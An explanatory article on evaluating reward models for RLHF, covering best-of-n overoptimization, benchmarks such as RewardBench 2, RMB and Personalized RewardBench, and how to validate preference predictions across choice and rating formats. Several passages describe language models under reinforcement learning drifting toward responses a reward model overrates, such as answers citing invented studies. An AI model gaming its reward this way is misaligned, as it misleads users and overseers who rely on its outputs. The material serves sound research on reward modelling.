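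Suppose one in every 100 responses from a language model is bad, but the reward model scores it above all the others, perhaps because it cites impressive but invented studies. Suppose also that the reward model correctly orders 97% of the pairs that don't include such a response. A random pair includes one only about 2% of the time (1 − 0.99²), so even if the reward model gets all of those pairs wrong, its pairwise accuracy is still about 95%.

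If 1% of responses are overrated, a preference model used for best-of-n selection picks an overrated response whenever the n candidates include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^n.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of picking an overrated response |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 64 | 47% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 400 | 98% |

A reward model that is right on only 90% of random pairs could select much better responses at n = 100 if its mistakes are on close calls, where picking the wrong response does little harm. A test on 500 random pairs would still favour the first model, because only about ten of them would include an overrated response. Log loss would show this problem more clearly than accuracy. If the first model is 99.9% confident in each of those mistakes, they add about 0.14 to its average loss.

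Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse. Best-of-n selection only chooses among responses the language model already writes, whereas training changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more common. A kind of response that was too rare to appear in any test set can become the model's usual answer if it turns up during training and scores highly. Developers try to limit this with a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output has moved from the original model's.

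Lambert and Calandra described the general problem in 2023 as an objective mismatch. Developers fit the reward model to people's choices, train the language model to raise the reward, and evaluate the result in some third way, and success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured one form of this mismatch in 2022. They let a large reward model stand in for people and used its labels to train smaller reward models. As they optimised responses against a small model, its score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. This is called overoptimization. For best-of-n selection, the large model's score closely followed the curve

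R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and further selection lowers it. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, d is about 1.4 for 16 candidates and 1.9 for 100.

### RewardBench 2

Training a language model with every candidate reward model is computationally demanding, so researchers want a test that predicts the result using less compute. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from previously unreleased real conversations. In five of its six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. The reward model succeeds if it gives the correct response the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

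| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Has no factual errors | Two AI judges that had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | A program, with a manual check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Reaches the right answer | Majority vote of AI answers, with a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as written rules require | An AI judge, with a manual check |
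| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked, not an altered version | How the researchers generated the responses |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several valid answers | The researchers |

The Ties prompts include "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every valid colour above every invalid one, and the gap between valid and invalid answers should be larger than the spread among the valid ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each prompt in the smaller Ties domain counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

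Malik and colleagues considered human preference labels too subjective, so RewardBench 2 does not test reward models against human judgments. Its value therefore depends on how well it predicts performance in use. To measure this, they had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks, mostly tasks whose answers a program can check. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average scores of the responses they picked.

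That correlation may be lower in other settings. The 113 models ranged from very good to very bad, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The researchers also chose a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses. Stronger models got more of their 16 answers right, which left fewer wrong answers for the reward models to rule out.

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

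| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 like these, but trained on flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on a Tulu model, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

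The model with the best RewardBench 2 score, 72.9, was also the best selector of the 17, but training with it raised the language model's score only to 54.5. Training with a model that scored 49.8 on RewardBench 2 raised it to 60.2. Among the nine well-matched models, benchmark scores differed by up to 19 points, but training results were almost the same.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the language model it trains. They also found that reward models tend to favour text from their own base model, but this alone doesn't explain why the Llama-based reward models worked so well for best-of-16 selection and so badly for PPO training. One possibility is that PPO moved the language model towards responses that those reward models misjudged, while best-of-16 only chose among responses from the original model. The evidence that lineage matters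 is limited, because it comes from three closely related reward models and one language model.

The researchers also tested all 17 on PPE Preference, the large set of human votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy ranged only from 59.5% to 63.5% among the 14 models that were not trained on flipped labels. For these 14, accuracy on human votes was a good guide to best-of-16 performance but a poor one to performance after PPO, with correlations of about 0.9 and −0.3 calculated from the published figures. The correlations for RewardBench 2 scores are about 0.7 and −0.7. These values are rough because many of the models are near copies of each other, and the negative ones mostly reflect the poor training results of the Llama-based models. Even so, two reward models that both predicted 63.5% of the human votes produced language models that scored 59.5 and 56.4 after PPO.

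Malik and colleagues also cite other work by Razin's group showing that training depends on how much a reward model's scores vary across the language model's responses to a prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this variation, so a reward model could rank every response correctly but give them such similar scores that the language model learns slowly.

### Harder tests and stronger training

A test can also be made more like actual use by having the reward model pick the best response from a list. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rate responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale, then built more than 18,000 pairs from responses with different ratings. They also built lists in which the reward model must score a winner above every loser. GPT-4o was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of the lists. Lists can separate models that perform similarly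 on pairs. On harmlessness, Starling-RM-34B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right on 79.5% and 76.4% of pairs, respectively, but on 67.4% and 51.8% of lists.

Zhou and colleagues report that RMB scores correlate positively with the quality of best-of-n selections on other benchmarks, and that scores on the lists predict this quality better than scores on the pairs. Both kinds of test rely on GPT-4's judgments. When three people compared the responses in a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Part of the disagreement could come from the format, because GPT-4 rated each response while the people chose between two.

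Results from reinforcement learning can differ from results on either kind of test. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced POLAR, a family of reward models that score a response by comparing it with a reference response. The models first learn to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model, and then train on human rankings. The versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on preference tests. On science and technology questions, for example, they beat the best competitor by 24.9 and 26.2 percentage points. But when Dou and colleagues used each version to train four language models, the larger version led to a higher average score across 20 benchmarks for all four, by between about half a point and 3.6 points.

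Half a point could be chance variation between training runs, but 3.6 points is harder to explain that way. In a further experiment, reward models that skipped the first stage of training remained competitive on preference tests, but the language model trained with them scored 2.4 to 3.2 points lower than when trained with the full POLAR models.

Four reward models on RMB's leaderboard also seem to appear in the POLAR experiments, though perhaps not in identical versions. Of these, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model had the lowest RMB score, 0.602, but gave the best training results on all four language models. Its lead over Skywork's smaller model, which had the highest of the four RMB scores, was only 0.2 to 0.8 points. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, while many of the 20 benchmarks in the POLAR experiments test reasoning, coding and knowledge. The rankings may therefore differ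 as much because they measure different things as because RMB fails to predict training results.

### Six models are too few to rank a benchmark

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what an individual user wants. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a list of points that mattered to the person asking. An AI model wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them. The researchers then used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from a very small language model, and separately to train that model with PPO. A larger AI model judged the results against the same lists.

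Accuracy on Ma and colleagues' benchmark had a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, of only 0.26 with best-of-16 results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both values match those calculated from the published rankings of the six models. Ma and colleagues nevertheless describe this accuracy as a faithful predictor of performance in use.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Accuracy rank | Best-of-16 rank | PPO rank |
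|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 6 | 2 | 2 |

A random ranking of six models would score 0.26 or higher about a third of the time, and 0.37 or higher a quarter of the time. The values also depend heavily on InternLM2 1.8B, which was the least accurate model but the second best in use. Leaving it out raises them to 0.70 and 0.90. The study therefore can't establish whether the benchmark predicts performance in use well or badly.

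Ma and colleagues defend the rankings by noting that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly 770 to 1,070 pairs per domain. That makes each accuracy fairly precise, but the correlation across reward models has only six data points. The two older benchmarks in their comparison had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, and with so few models, a few swapped ranks could account for the difference between those benchmarks and theirs.

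The PPO results were also erratic. After training with Skywork 8B, the language model's score rose from 0.15 to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell from 0.14 to 0.02 on questions about society. The researchers had set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalize the language model for drifting far from its starting point. Overoptimization or unstable training could explain such results even if the reward model predicted preferences reasonably well.

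### Who judges the outcome

A test by use still needs a human or AI judge, which may share the reward model's mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' study, the AI judge preferred the same response as human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but those pairs were easy because one response deliberately covered the user's points and the other avoided them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge gave the avoiding responses an average of 0.39, while people gave them 0.12. If the judge is too generous to responses that miss the point, a reward model with the same weakness could select such responses and still score well. Agreement on the benchmark pairs doesn't rule this out, and Ma and colleagues did not report a human check of the responses that the reward models selected.

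Some researchers use a second reward model to evaluate responses. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained language models to balance goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then rescored the responses with reward models not used in training. Their own method stayed ahead. A competing method, Rewards-in-Context, had done well under the original reward models but collapsed under the new ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had fitted the original reward models instead of the goals behind them.

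A second reward model can therefore expose errors peculiar to the first, but it is much less useful for finding errors that both models learned from similar data. If both were trained on side-by-side choices that favour long poems, the second will give high scores to the long poems that the first selects. Gao and colleagues' curves have the same limitation as Wu's label-corruption experiment, because both measure quality with a reward model.

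Programs that check mathematical answers or run code avoid this problem, which is a strength of most tasks in Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 experiment. But no program can check whether a father would enjoy reading a goldfish poem to his daughter.

### What fresh human judgments add

Collecting new human judgments of the responses a reward model selects focuses people's effort where the model's errors matter most. In the opening example, if the model selected one of 100 candidates for each of 50 prompts, about 32 of the 50 selected responses would be overrated, compared with about ten overrated responses in 500 random pairs. The people judging them would still have to look up the invented studies to recognise the fault.

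These judgments also become outdated. Zhou and colleagues point out that developers have to pay for new outcome evaluations whenever the reward model or language model changes. The language model changes continually during reinforcement learning, so approval of its responses early in training is weak evidence about the quality of later ones.

Fresh judgments can also repeat a bias that comes from the response format. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the target quality u has a variance of 1 across responses and the format component b_1 of choices has a variance of 0.5. A reward model that has learned u + b_1 picks the response it scores highest out of 100. On average, the highest of 100 normally distributed scores is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 3.07 points. Since u accounts for two thirds of the variance in the scores, only 2.05 of those points are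 a real gain in quality, and the other 1.02 come from the format component. A reward model that had learned only u would gain 2.51 points of quality.

If people compare the selected responses side by side with typical ones, their choices will also reflect an advantage of 3.07, and a second reward model trained on choices would give the same figure. The biased reward model would then appear better than the ideal one, by 3.07 to 2.51. If people instead rated the responses, and the format component of their ratings was independent of b_1, the gain would be 2.05 for the biased model and 2.51 for the ideal one, so the ideal model would appear better. Results for Bansal and colleagues' selectors depended in a similar way on whether the judges chose or rated, though this dependence was statistically uncertain.

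## How to run a validation across formats

A developer can test whether a reward model has learned more than the answers to one question by asking people several questions about the same responses and comparing the model's predictions with each set of answers. Designing the study is the hardest part, because inconsistent answers, differences between people and different uses of a rating scale can all look like effects of the question format.

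### Naming the target and choosing the formats

The developer first writes down the target judgment, including who makes it and what they know at the time. For an assistant that answers questions about medicines, the target could be which of two answers a patient would rather have received, once a pharmacist has pointed out any errors. That is specific enough to show what an ordinary annotation task leaves out, whereas "users prefer its answers" is too vague to test.

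The study needs at least two formats, and one should differ from the training format in ways that are likely to matter. If the reward model learned from side-by-side choices, rating each answer alone is a good candidate, because it changes both the kind of judgment people make and what they can see. A drop in accuracy could then come from either change. A third format, in which people rate both answers side by side, would separate their effects.

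### Collecting the judgments

People should judge the same pairs in every format. If the choices covered one set of answers and the ratings another, a drop in accuracy might only mean that the second set was harder. Each format also needs the same number of people per pair, since an average of many judgments is less noisy than an average of a few. When Zhao and colleagues compared ratings and choices of Chinese paintings, they ran extra checks with equal numbers of judgments and annotators, and experts still agreed more when choosing than when rating.

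Having the same people answer in both formats keeps differences in taste out of the comparison. But people may remember their first answer and repeat it, or repeat a misreading. The errors in the two formats are then correlated, and *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* shows that measurement error can inflate a correlation as well as reduce it. Using different people for each format avoids this problem, but any disagreement could then come from differences between the people rather than the formats, so the study needs larger panels.

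A reasonable compromise is for everyone to use both formats, at least two weeks apart, in an order chosen at random for each person. In the first session, some people choose between the same answers that others rate, so that session also provides a comparison between different people. If the two formats agree much better when the same person uses both than when different people do, and the same difference doesn't appear when a single format is repeated, memory is a likely cause.

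To measure noise, everyone should also answer some of the questions again in the same format, again after two weeks. If people answered again in the same format after five minutes but switched formats after two weeks, they would remember their earlier answers in the same-format test, and their choices would look too reliable. The developer would then blame the format for differences caused by forgetting and changes of mind.

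Before collecting any data, the developer should choose the main measure and decide how to treat ties, on what grounds to exclude participants and what result will count as failure. These decisions can change the outcome, and a developer who has already seen the results could choose whichever rules favour the model.

Suppose five people judge each of 400 pairs in both formats and later repeat 100 of the pairs. They make 2,500 choices and, with two ratings per pair, 5,000 ratings. If a choice takes two minutes and a rating takes one, the work takes about 167 hours and costs $5,000 at $30 an hour. Collecting only the 2,000 original choices would cost $2,000. A full ranking can be much more expensive, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items. Zhao and colleagues collected 3,750 ratings but 45,900 choices for the same 150 paintings, even though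 they used only half of the possible pairs within each category. A team that can't afford the whole design can still repeat some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated questions is informative, though they don't say how small it can be.

### Predicting different kinds of answer from one score

A score doesn't predict a rating until someone specifies how one turns into the other. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general recipe, which they developed for robots that learn from people. They treat any piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has laid the options out. Each option corresponds to some behaviour by the robot, and the probability that a person picks option c is

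P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / (sum of exp(β × r) over all the options)

where r(c) is the reward of the corresponding behaviour and β measures how closely people's answers follow the reward. If β is zero, people answer at random, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the best option. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen stopping over letting it continue, so the robot can infer that its plan was worse than doing nothing.

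When the options are two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the score difference multiplied by β. When a person simply approves or disapproves of one behaviour, Jeon and colleagues suppose that she is comparing it with what she expected:

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r − r_expected)))

What she expected acts as a threshold. A rating from 1 to 7 can be treated as six such thresholds, t1 to t6, placed in order along the scale. The standard model for this kind of data, ordinal logistic regression, uses

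P(rating above k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s × r + o − t_k)))

where s is the scale for this format and o is an offset, which is higher for lenient raters. For choices, the scale multiplies the score difference, and the offset can represent a lean towards whichever response comes first.

Of the two goldfish poems, poem A scored 2.4 and poem B scored 1.4. With a scale of 1 and no offset, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose poem A. If ratings have a scale of 0.5, with thresholds of 0.5 between ratings of 4 and 5 and 2 between 5 and 6, poem A has a 31% chance of a 6 or 7, and poem B has a 21% chance. The most likely rating for both poems could still be a 5. One person can therefore rate the poems equally even when poem A has a clear lead in choices and both formats rank the poems in the same order.

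The developer keeps the reward model fixed, fits the scale, offset and thresholds on a calibration split, such as 100 of the 400 pairs, and measures log loss on the other 300. If the model's log loss on ratings is poor at the scale used for choices but good after this fitting, its scores were in the right order but on the wrong scale. Raw Bradley-Terry scores can also include a different constant for each prompt, which the developer can remove by applying the ordered thresholds to the difference between two ratings for the same prompt.

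Jeon and colleagues combine different kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. Each kind has its own β, but they all depend on the same reward. To test whether the formats share a reward, the developer fits one model with a shared reward and a separate scale for each format, fits another with a separate reward for each format, and compares their log loss on held-out pairs. If separate rewards predict clearly better, the formats differ in more than noise and scale.

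Claims about how much better one answer is than another need a measure besides accuracy. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Pearson Distance Correlation, which compares the sizes of the predicted and true gaps between answers. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. It ignores the direction of each gap, so it can be high even when the model puts some pairs in the wrong order, and it can therefore only supplement accuracy. Nobody knows the true gaps between real answers, so a developer would have to use a proxy such as average rating differences, which are noisy and depend partly on the rating format.

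### Allowing for noise

Suppose the developer gives each pair a choice score, the share of the five people who chose the first answer, and a rating score, the average difference between the two answers' ratings. Across the pairs, the two scores have a correlation of 0.45. That looks low, but repeated choices have a correlation of only 0.70 with the original ones, and repeated ratings only 0.60. These figures are the retest reliabilities. As Traub, in *Classical Test Theory in Historical Perspective*, recounts, Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to allow for such noise:

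corrected correlation = 0.45 / √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.69

If the two formats differed only in noise, the observed correlation would have been √(0.70 × 0.60), or about 0.65. Noise therefore explains only part of the disagreement between choices and ratings. A curved relationship could explain a little more, because the share choosing an answer cannot exceed 100% while the rating difference can keep growing. Correlating the ranks as well would show whether the curve matters.

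The corrected figure is less certain than the observed one because it depends on three estimates. With 400 pairs and 100 repeats, the standard-error formula in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.84, which excludes 1. With fewer repeats or noisier answers, the correction can become useless. In a simulation from *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

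Correcting a correlation for noise does not improve predictions, as Schumacker points out in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*. The corrected correlation estimates how closely the formats would agree without noise, not how often a reward model will match the next person's rating.

### An invented study of 400 pairs

Suppose the developer trains one reward model on choices and another on ratings. Both models train on the same answers, with similar numbers of judgments from the same pool of people, so the main difference between them is the response format. For each of the 400 test pairs, the developer then compares the answer each model scores higher with the answer most people chose and with the answer that has the higher average rating. Measuring accuracy doesn't require fitting a scale, so the developer can use all 400 pairs.

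| Trained on | Accuracy on new choices | Human ceiling | Accuracy on new ratings | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 76% ± 4 | 82% (78–85) | 66% ± 5 | 78% (74–82) |
| Ratings | 67% ± 5 | 82% (78–85) | 74% ± 4 | 78% (74–82) |

The ceilings follow from the retest reliabilities. A model that had learned everything repeatable about the choices would correlate with the choice scores at √0.70. If the scores are roughly normal, the arcsine formula converts that correlation to 82%.

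Ratings are noisier than choices, so a choice-trained model should lose some accuracy on them. If noise were the only difference, a model with 76% accuracy on choices should get about 74% on ratings, but the choice-trained model gets 66%. The rating-trained model should improve to about 76% on choices, but it falls to 67%.

Each model also predicts people's judgments better than the other in the format it was trained on. If the two models order 128 of the pairs differently, the choice-trained model is right on 82 of these when people choose, and the rating-trained model on 46. When people rate, the rating-trained model is right on 80 and the choice-trained model on 48. If the models were equally good, splits this uneven would each occur less than 1% of the time. Together with the corrected correlation of 0.69, these results are good evidence of a format component, though they don't show which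 format is closer to what a well-informed patient would prefer.

Other results would support other conclusions.

| Result for the choice-trained model | Likely explanation | What the developer can claim |
|---|---|---|
| 76% on choices and 74% on ratings, with a corrected correlation near 1 | Noise | The model predicts people's order in both formats |
| The same accuracies, but poor log loss on ratings until the developer refits the scale | Scale | The order carries over, but the sizes of the score gaps do not |
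| 76% on choices and 66% on ratings, with the opposite pattern for the rating-trained model | Format component | The model predicts choices |
| 76% on choices and 74% on ratings, but people reverse many judgments once they know the facts | Shared bias | The model predicts what people say before they know the facts |

A study of this size can also be inconclusive. If the choice-trained model got 70% on ratings, the interval would run from about 65.5% to 74.5%, which includes the 74% expected from noise alone. Reliably distinguishing 70% from 74% would take roughly 1,400 pairs, even if the 74% were known exactly.

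### Measuring more than one quality

Asking only which answer is better overall can hide how the format affects people's judgments. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. For the medicine assistant, the traits could be accuracy and warmth, and the methods could be choice and rating. People would choose which answer is more accurate and which is warmer, then rate each answer on both traits. The numbers below are invented, and those in brackets are retest reliabilities.

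| | Accuracy, choice | Warmth, choice | Accuracy, rating | Warmth, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, choice | (0.70) | | | |
| Warmth, choice | 0.50 | (0.70) | | |
| Accuracy, rating | 0.45 | 0.25 | (0.60) | |
| Warmth, rating | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | (0.60) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements. Correlations between measures of the same quality in different formats, here 0.45 and 0.40, should be well above zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different qualities in different formats, which are 0.25. The data meet both requirements. The third requirement is that the same-quality correlations exceed those between different qualities in the same format. This holds for the ratings, where accuracy and warmth correlate at 0.35, but not for the choices, where they correlate at 0.50. When people choose, their judgments of accuracy are more closely related to their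 judgments of warmth than to their own accuracy ratings. One explanation is that people who see two answers side by side pick a favourite and then prefer it on every quality. The fourth requirement is that the qualities relate to one another in the same pattern in every format, which would take at least three qualities to check.

A bias that affects both formats would raise all the correlations between them, including the 0.25. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend checking how much the same-quality correlations exceed the others, because the absolute size of a correlation may partly reflect what the methods share.

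The original method compares raw correlations, so differences in noise can distort its results. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, ask several questions about each trait, use the answers to correct for noise, and test the requirements statistically. In the invented matrix, the choices still fail after this correction, because the correlation between accuracy and warmth rises to 0.71, while the correlation between the two measures of accuracy rises only to 0.69.

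### Looking for biases that all formats share

A model and its annotators could favour long answers in every format. The developer can check for this by measuring accuracy on pairs whose answers have nearly the same length. Suppose 120 of the 400 pairs qualify, and the choice-trained model's accuracy falls from 76% to 60% on them. If the human ceiling on these pairs is still about 82%, the model probably relies on length. The developer has to recalculate the ceiling for these pairs because answers of similar length may also be closer in quality and harder for people to separate.

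Relying on length is a mistake only if length isn't useful. To check, the developer could take 100 answers and write a padded version of each, with the same information in more words. If people choose the padded version in 65 cases and rate it higher in 63, both formats probably share a bias towards length. The main alternative explanation is that repetition makes the answers easier to follow, which the developer could test by asking readers questions about the content.

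To check whether people believe false statements, which padding doesn't test, the company could have a pharmacist explain the errors in 100 pairs before people judge them again. These informed judgments are the target the company wrote down at the start. If the majority reverses in 20 pairs where choices and ratings had agreed, the two formats shared errors that comparing them could not have detected.

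People can also misread a question the same way every time, and repeating or rewording it won't reveal this. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the question, or testing statistically whether different groups interpret it differently.

### When the model fails in the second format

One remedy is to train on both formats, using Jeon and colleagues' shared reward with a separate β for each format. If a model in the invented study learned the average of the two formats as precisely as the other models learned one, it would get about 73% on choices and 71% on ratings. In each format, it would do worse than the model trained on that format but better than the model trained on the other. Its accuracy on what the two formats have in common would be 78%, compared with 75% for the choice-trained model.

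However, a shared reward is a compromise, and the format with more data or a higher β will have more influence on it. The developer could instead fit a shared score plus a correction for each format, and use only the shared score to select answers. But with only two formats, the developer can't determine how much of the difference between them to assign to each. An equal split is an assumption, and the target may be much closer to one format than to the other. Training on both choices and ratings also means that neither can serve as the held-out format, so the next cross-format validation would need a third format or a sample of target judgments.

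An easier remedy is to restrict the claim to "This model predicts which of two answers people pick when they see them side by side." That claim is accurate and sometimes sufficient, for example in an app that offers two drafts, but it is not sufficient for the medicine assistant, whose users see one answer.

The developer can also change the question. "Which answer would you rather have received if you were about to take this medicine?" is closer to the target than "Which answer is better?" and may lead people to weigh safety differently. The new wording creates a new format, so accuracy figures and ceilings measured with the old wording don't apply to it.

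### Training people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can also keep the preference model unchanged and try to influence how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, losing points for each move and gaining them for collecting coins and reaching its destination. They taught participants the scoring and had them compare pairs of short paths. Unlike with poems, the researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check what an algorithm learned from the answers.

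The algorithm has to assume something about how people compare paths. They might prefer the path with the higher partial return, which is the number of points it collects, or the path with the better decisions, measured by regret. Regret is how much a path's moves gave up compared with the best possible play. A winning lottery ticket has a high return, but buying it may still have been a poor decision.

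Showing people the return or regret of each path, or training them to calculate it, made their answers fit the corresponding assumption significantly better. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking which path had better immediate outcomes, instead of "Which path do you prefer?", significantly improved the fit to partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly improve the fit to regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to favour a third assumption significantly shifted the answers towards regret instead.

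Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then had the algorithm learn rewards from each set of answers, found the best play under those rewards, and scored that play with the true points. Better fit usually came with better play, with two exceptions. Training people to use partial return greatly improved the fit, but the learned rewards led to near-optimal play less often than those learned from untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the true rewards from answers based on partial return. In the second exception, people were trained to use regret in one game and then judged paths in a different one. Their answers fit no better than those of untrained people, but the learned rewards led to better play.

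The experiments on training and question wording had nine or ten people per condition, while the one that displayed each path's return or regret had about 40. In all of them, the researchers compared the quality of play by looking at curves, without significance tests. Still, the first exception shows why better fit isn't the same as better validity. An assumption can describe people's answers well even when those answers contain too little information about what the developer wants to learn.

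Training annotators of AI responses to follow a rule also risks replacing their own view of a good answer with the developer's. Same-format accuracy would still rise, because judgments that follow a simple rule are easy to predict. The researchers wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In the game, they could hold the rewards fixed by teaching everyone the same scoring, but annotators of medical answers have no such scoring to learn.

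A validation should measure the benefit of annotator training on people who haven't had it, in a format it didn't cover. Suppose the training raises the model's accuracy on the annotators' own choices from 76% to 84%, while its accuracy on untrained people's ratings stays at 66%. The annotators have become more predictable, but the model is no better at predicting untrained people's ratings.
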